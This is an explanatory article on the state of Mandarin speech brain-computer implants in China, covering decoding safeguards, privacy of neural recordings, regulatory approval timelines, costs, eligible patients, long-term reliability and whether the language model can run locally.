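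Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about things such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the decoded sentences because they could not tell whether these matched what the participants had been thinking. An LLM trained to repair faulty text could turn such gibberish into a believable sentence, which might look like a private confession even though the person had never thought it.

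The study tested two safeguards. One was for implants that decode attempted speech, where the researchers trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked because the brain signals also differed depending on whether the person intended to move. The decoder still decoded attempted speech accurately and largely ignored inner speech, but the researchers tested it only on stored recordings.

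For implants that use inner speech, researchers added a keyword that the user had to think before the system would decode anything. In live tests with one woman, the system responded correctly 98.75% of the time, equivalent to one mistake in 80 trials. The keyword adds a short delay whenever the user unlocks the system, but it would be worth having on a Chinese implant if the patient imagined words instead of mouthing them.

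Other people's speech can trigger an implant too. *Don’t put words in my mouth* tested five people with ECoG electrodes, the type NeuroXess uses. Decoders that reliably detected the participants' own syllables could also react when the participants were only listening. An LLM could then turn a false trigger from a television into a complete sentence in the patient's voice.

Training can prevent much of this. In *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, researchers trained a system on data that included brain recordings of two people with paralysed vocal tracts as they read and listened. The system then produced no false activations during long periods of listening, reading or mental imagery. The method needs extra recordings, but the patient doesn't have to do anything more during a conversation.

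### Who may use the recordings?

Stored recordings raise a longer-lasting privacy problem, because future software may extract more from them than current software can. A patient who agrees to the decoding of attempted speech has not necessarily agreed to have the recordings searched later for inner speech. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told Michigan Public (2025) that protections for mental privacy were lagging behind the technology.

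Private recordings also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a system is guessing. Kunz and colleagues published the neural data needed to reproduce their findings, so other researchers can run their own noise and shuffling tests. Yuan and colleagues released their code but, for ethical reasons, share the recordings only on request. As a compromise, hospitals could use their own computers to run tests designed by outside researchers and release only the results.

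China's science ministry issued non-binding ethics guidelines for BCI research in February 2024. Under the guidelines, researchers should obtain informed consent, protect privacy, and avoid devices that weaken people's ability to make their own decisions. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, generally requires separate consent for the use of sensitive data, including health information, but does not mention neural data by name.

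Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. For a patient in China, the consent form may therefore matter as much as any specialised rule. It should state who can keep the recordings, whether a company can use them to train other models, and whether the patient can have them deleted.

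## When could patients receive a speech implant?

In early December 2026, people in China could get a speech implant only by joining a trial. NEO, the only brain implant on sale there, restores hand movement. On 8 December, NeuroXess announced that its speech implant had begun a registration trial, which collects the evidence a regulator needs to approve a device for sale. Judging by how long movement implants have taken, a speech implant is unlikely to win approval before 2028. The first approved implant would probably suit only some of the people who have lost their speech.

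| Implant | Purpose | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle) | Hand movement | On sale, with 14 commercial implantations |
| NeuroXess movement implant | Hand movement | Registration trial since July |
| Beinao-1 | Movement | Trial recruitment complete, application planned for 2027 |
| NeuroXess speech implant | Speech | Registration trial announced on 8 December |
| StairMed speech implant | Speech | Early trial, with four patients planned |

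### NEO, the implant on sale

NEO is for people who cannot grasp objects because of a spinal cord injury in the neck. According to 虎嗅's *全球首例！中国脑机接口落地，370万名脊髓损伤患者迎来新希望* (2026), NEO entered China's fast-track review for innovative devices in August 2024. China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), approved it on 13 March 2026. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital carried out the first commercial implantation on 13 July.

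The patient, a man surnamed Xu, had injured his neck in a car accident ten years earlier. He told Yicai Global (*China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*, 2026) that he can now pick up objects and pour water with the glove, but would like lighter equipment and finer control of his fingers.

Three months after surgery, all 32 participants in NEO's registration trial met its standard for grasping with the device's help. Without the glove, 68.8% had improved by at least six points on a standard test of arm and hand function. 虎嗅 reports no adverse events related to the device. Huashan's president, Mao Ying, says that after 12 months 81.3% had significantly better arm and hand function without any external aid. Some of that improvement may have come from the training, since patients have to practise for six hours a day for at least a month.

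These results are only weak evidence that a speech implant would work. To control the glove, NEO has to recognise a few intentions, such as grasping and letting go, while a Mandarin speech decoder has to distinguish about 400 syllables.

NEO's first months on sale also show how slowly an approved implant can reach patients. In 吕's *国资联合领投脑虎科技7亿元B轮融资，脑机接口企业加码临床与量产*, Neuracle reports that by late September it had sold 13 systems and had more than 70 firm or prospective orders, and that surgeons had implanted eight of the systems sold. By 5 December, there had been 14 commercial implantations.

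China has more than 3.7 million people with spinal cord injuries, but few of them qualify for NEO. According to 虎嗅, the main conditions are that patients are 18 to 65 years old, have been stable for six months, and have a working motor cortex and good cognition. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* adds that they must still have some function in their upper arms.

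### Implants on trial

NeuroXess started a registration trial of its movement implant at Huashan on 7 July, IT之家 reports. Two weeks later, regulators accepted the implant for fast-track review. This shortens the approval process, but the company still has to complete the trial. Qi reports that NeuroXess had completed "60 clinical trials" by then. These were almost certainly patients, not separate trials, because 吕 uses a Chinese word for individual cases when giving a later figure of 65.

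The speech trial is also based at Huashan, with other hospitals in Shanghai, Jiangxi, Jiangsu and Tianjin taking part. According to IT之家, it is mainly for people with severe speech impairment caused by stroke and similar conditions. NeuroXess calls the device the world's first implanted speech BCI to enter a registration trial for these patients. Its announcement does not give the number of participants, the outcome measures or the end date.

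Both NeuroXess implants have flexible electrodes on the brain's surface and a battery under the skin of the chest. Safety results from the movement trial may therefore help the company's case for the speech implant, but they cannot show whether it lets people communicate. NeuroXess has not announced fast-track status for the speech implant.

The trial of StairMed's implant is at an earlier stage. A woman with ALS was the first of four planned patients, and the researchers told 江庆龄 that they will use the results from all four to decide whether to start a registration trial.

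#### Beinao-1 and its speech patient

Beinao-1 is further along, but it is a movement implant. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing developed it with the company NeuCyber for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries or strokes. In July, Global Times' *China's Beinao No.1 BCI System Completes 16 Implantations* (2026) reported 16 implantations, with 36 planned for the year. By October the total had passed 44, according to China Economic Net's *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026).

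The team has finished recruiting for the trial and plans to apply for approval in 2027. China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) reports that the team hopes to begin pilot use that year in leading hospitals across the country. A second device, Beinao-2, records single neurons with electrodes that enter the brain tissue. In June it was being tested in large animals, and the team planned to begin testing it in patients by the end of 2026.

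In 2025, a woman with ALS used Beinao-1 to ask for water and to say that she would like to go walking with her family, according to Yan (2025), in *China moves ahead with research into brain-computer interfaces*. With a 62-word vocabulary and 52% accuracy, she could not have relied on the system for conversation. Approval of Beinao-1 for movement would not establish that it works for speech.

#### How many people have implants?

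About 120 people in China had lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month by early December, according to industry conference figures reported by Yicai Global. Most of them probably have movement implants. Beinao-1's 44 patients, the 32 in NEO's trial and NEO's 14 commercial patients add up to 90, although a few of these may have had their implants for less than a month.

The total is a poor guide to speech decoding, because most of the Mandarin speech studies recorded epilepsy patients whose electrodes were implanted only briefly. Published accounts identify only two people with ALS who used longer-term implants to produce Mandarin: the Beinao-1 patient and the woman with the StairMed implant.

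#### Why 2028 is an optimistic date

NEO took 19 months to get from fast-track review to approval. One of the first Beinao-1 patients received the implant in February 2025. The team plans to submit its application in 2027, about two years after that, and the regulator would then have to review it. NeuroXess said in October 2026 that it aimed to bring its products into widespread medical use within two years, but gave no separate date for speech.

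The speech trial team still has to recruit patients, operate on them and follow them for months before the company can apply for approval. Approval in 2028 would require all of this to go smoothly. Until the implant is approved, patients will be able to get one only by joining a trial.

### How China shortens the path

On 30 June 2026, the NMPA issued separate guidelines for classifying and naming medical BCIs. 钱童心's *脑机接口临床准入门槛提高，划清“消费”与“医疗”界限* (2026) explains that a medical BCI must measure signals from the central nervous system and decode them in real time. It must also let the patient interact with a device, or give feedback, for a clinical purpose such as replacing a lost function. A speech implant fits this definition.

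The guidelines put every implanted BCI in Class III, the category for the highest-risk medical devices. Products for entertainment, enhancement or everyday assistance do not count as medical devices, so companies can sell them without medical device approval but cannot claim medical benefits. Chen Yuan, NeuroXess's clinical director, told 钱童心 that the guidelines give companies a clear route to registration and provide a basis for insurance coverage and hospital purchasing.

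The guidelines save companies time by telling them early what kind of application to prepare, but Class III status does not make approval easier. For speech implants, the regulator may also have to decide what happens when a company replaces the LLM after approval. A new model could turn the same brain signals into different sentences, so the change might require new tests even if the implant stayed the same.

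Hospitals speed up the earlier stages because their doctors can run small studies, with approval from an ethics committee, before a company begins a registration trial. These studies let a team find out whether an idea works and improve the device before committing to a large trial. Li Xiaojian, a professor who also founded a BCI company, told Qi that China benefits from its many patients and extensive clinical resources.

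Many hospitals now have BCI clinics, but most of them screen people for research. By the end of 2025, Beijing Tiantan Hospital's clinic had handled more than 1,600 consultations, online and in person. According to 张美芽's *“脑机接口进医保”，医院门诊挤满了想试一试的人* (2026), only about 10% of people who ask about BCIs qualify for a study or training. Most studies do not charge participants for the device.

#### Who pays?

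Several provinces and cities created price codes for BCI procedures before any implant was on sale. A price code lets a hospital charge for an operation and gives insurers a defined item to cover. Without one, an approved device could go unused while officials decided how to bill for it. After NEO's approval in March, Huashan filed its price with the insurance authorities on 28 April and implanted the first device 11 weeks later.

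The codes cover only a small part of the cost. 张美芽 reports fees of 6,500 to 7,980 yuan for putting in an implant and 3,139 to 3,500 yuan for taking it out. NEO's list price is 475,000 yuan, according to 吕, so the surgical fee adds less than 2%. 于泳's *商业健康险投出创新药械“信任票”* (2026) reports that basic health insurance can cover the surgical fee, but that the electrodes, chips and other parts of a system cost more than 300,000 yuan.

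In Shanghai, a low-cost supplementary insurance plan now covers up to 150,000 yuan of the cost of these materials, according to 虎嗅's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (2026). After a full payout, a NEO patient would still pay about 325,000 yuan of the list price. 张 (2026) gives a similar figure, more than 300,000 yuan, in *40万元临床应用！华山医院完成上市植入式脑机接口手部运动功能代偿系统首方*.

NeuroXess has not announced a price for its speech implant. If it cost about as much as NEO, most families could not afford it without much better insurance. Patients would also have to pay for follow-up care, training and repairs over many years.

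### How the United States compares

The United States had not approved any BCI implant for sale when Scientific American covered NEO's approval. Neuralink had 21 participants in its trial by January 2026, and the American companies Synchron and Paradromics were also running trials. The US regulator can also delay a company's first human trial. In 2022 it rejected Neuralink's request to start one, and it approved a trial the following year.

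China is ahead in getting a movement implant to market, but American researchers have published much stronger evidence for speech implants. Li Xiaojian told Qi that American projects move more slowly and put more emphasis on proven clinical results. For someone who cannot speak, the American lead in speech research may matter more than China's earlier approval of a movement implant.

### Who might benefit?

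The best candidates are people whose language is intact and who can still try to speak. They include many people with ALS and some who have had a brainstem stroke. ALS can affect thinking and language, so doctors would need to test both before operating. Many patients do remain clear-headed throughout the disease, and 陈潇雨 reports that a Huashan doctor described ALS patients this way.

NeuroXess estimates that China has about 50,000 people with ALS and 8 million with severe speech impairment after a stroke. The company's implant decodes attempts to move the mouth and throat. The stroke figure greatly overstates the likely demand for this implant, because it probably includes many people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage that can make it hard to find words, build sentences or understand what others say.

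Suppose a person with aphasia wants water but tries to say "book". A perfect decoder of mouth movements would output "book". If the whole sentence were "I want to drink a book", an LLM might detect the error. If it were "Please pass me the book", nothing in the sentence would indicate an error, so the LLM would leave it unchanged.

The StairMed team hopes to extend its work to aphasia, which would probably require a decoder that uses brain activity related to meaning, or a different kind of treatment. Poo Mu-ming, a senior neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told 江庆龄 that future implants could also stimulate the brain and use its ability to adapt as part of treatment. None of the Mandarin speech implants announced so far does this.

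#### When should a patient have the operation?

The best time to operate may differ between stroke and ALS. Speech often improves in the months after a stroke, so operating too early could expose someone to surgery they would not have needed. ALS gets worse, and many people die within a few years of diagnosis, so an implant approved in 2028 would come too late for some people who have it now.

Operating early in ALS could make the decoder easier to train, because patients can still make sounds that help researchers label the brain signals. But patients who can still make themselves understood have less to gain from brain surgery. A trial could compare people at different stages to see whether operating early leads to better communication later.

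Existing aids also affect the decision. Cai Lei, a former vice-president of the online retailer JD.com, has had ALS for more than six years and communicates one character at a time by eye tracking. In June 2026 he said he would connect to a BCI if he could no longer see, 张美芽 reports. An implant could be most valuable to people who cannot use eye tracking or find it too slow or tiring.

### Why epilepsy results do not settle the matter

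The epilepsy studies showed that electrodes can pick up useful information about Mandarin speech, but mostly in people who could speak normally. They did not test whether people who have lost their speech can use an implant for years.

Epilepsy patients already had electrodes for medical reasons, so taking part in speech research usually added little surgical risk. A person with ALS would have an operation purely to communicate, so the speech system has to provide enough benefit to justify the risk of surgery.

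A short hospital study also cannot show what happens as a disease progresses. ALS can damage the motor cortex over months and years, so a decoder that works soon after surgery might gradually lose the signals it needs.

### What a speech implant still has to prove

At a conference in Beijing on 21 November 2026, Minmin Luo, who directs the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, said of BCIs, "Now that we can do it, the question is: so what?" According to China Economic Net, Luo argued that companies must show that BCIs can do things that tools such as voice commands and eye tracking cannot. He also suggested that people with severe paralysis might care more about basic bodily functions, standing or walking than about moving a computer cursor.

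The objection came from an insider, since Luo's institute helped develop Beinao-1. It applies more strongly to implants that control a cursor than to speech implants, because people who cannot speak cannot use voice commands. But eye tracking is a serious competitor to a speech implant. A fair trial would give patients both the implant and good eye-tracking equipment, and measure which they chose to use at home.

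#### Is the surgery safe?

Implanting electrodes can cause infection or bleeding. NeuroXess's electrodes lie on the surface of the brain without piercing it, which the company says avoids damage to the brain. Surgeons still have to open the skull and the membrane around the brain. The company puts the battery in the chest to keep its heat away from the brain, and uses surgical methods similar to those for deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease.

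Small trials can miss serious complications. If none of 32 people has a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 9% (95% confidence limit). NEO's good safety results also come from electrodes outside the brain's outer membrane, so they are not enough to show that implants under that membrane or inside the brain are safe.

#### Will the signal last?

Scar tissue can weaken the signal, and electrodes may move. If a device fails, the patient may need another operation to replace or remove it. 张美芽 reports that hospitals are still working out who should look after implants once a trial ends. This matters especially for speech implants, because a patient who comes to depend on one could lose their voice a second time.

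Beinao-1 has the largest body of Chinese data on long-term use. By October 2026, its longest-lasting implant had been in place for more than 20 months, and its implants had operated safely for a combined total of over 170,000 hours in 44 patients, an average of only about five months each. These figures don't show whether the implants could still decode speech accurately.

#### Can a family use it without an engineer?

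The best evidence that patients can use a speech implant at home long term comes from a man with ALS who has used an American one for nearly two years. According to 张梦然's *瘫痪失语者独立使用脑机接口近两年* (2026), he used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences. That averages more than five hours a day. Carers could start the system themselves after training.

His software recalibrates in the background to keep up with changes in his brain signals. A Mandarin system would need something similar, because repeating hours of training every few weeks would exhaust many patients. But if the software treated every sentence from the LLM as correct, it could train the neural decoder on the LLM's mistakes. Using only sentences the patient had approved would reduce this risk.

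The StairMed team is working to make its equipment more portable and easier to operate, and NeuroXess says its fully implanted design has no wires passing through the skin. Neither has published a long-term study of patients using a speech implant at home without engineers. Families would also need help from trained staff. Zhao Jizong, a neurosurgeon, considers the shortage of rehabilitation specialists the main bottleneck for BCIs in China, according to Global Times. Beijing has begun training people for this work, and officials aim to complete national clinical guidelines and technical standards by 2030.

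#### Can the language model run at home?

If the LLM runs on a remote server, a patient could lose the ability to speak whenever the internet connection fails. Running it on a computer at home would avoid this and keep the decoded sentences private, but the model has to be small enough to run on that computer.

The StairMed team's LLM has tens of billions of parameters. A model with 30 billion would need about 60 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 15 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Even the compressed version would be too big for most phones, though a powerful home computer could run it. The team has not said where its LLM runs.

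Smaller models could make this easier. The 7-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues trained for Mandarin would need about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or less than 4 gigabytes if compressed in the same way. A company could also install a small model as a backup for when the connection to a larger one fails. Before relying on it, researchers would need to test the complete system offline with the patient's own signals to measure how much accuracy and speed it loses.
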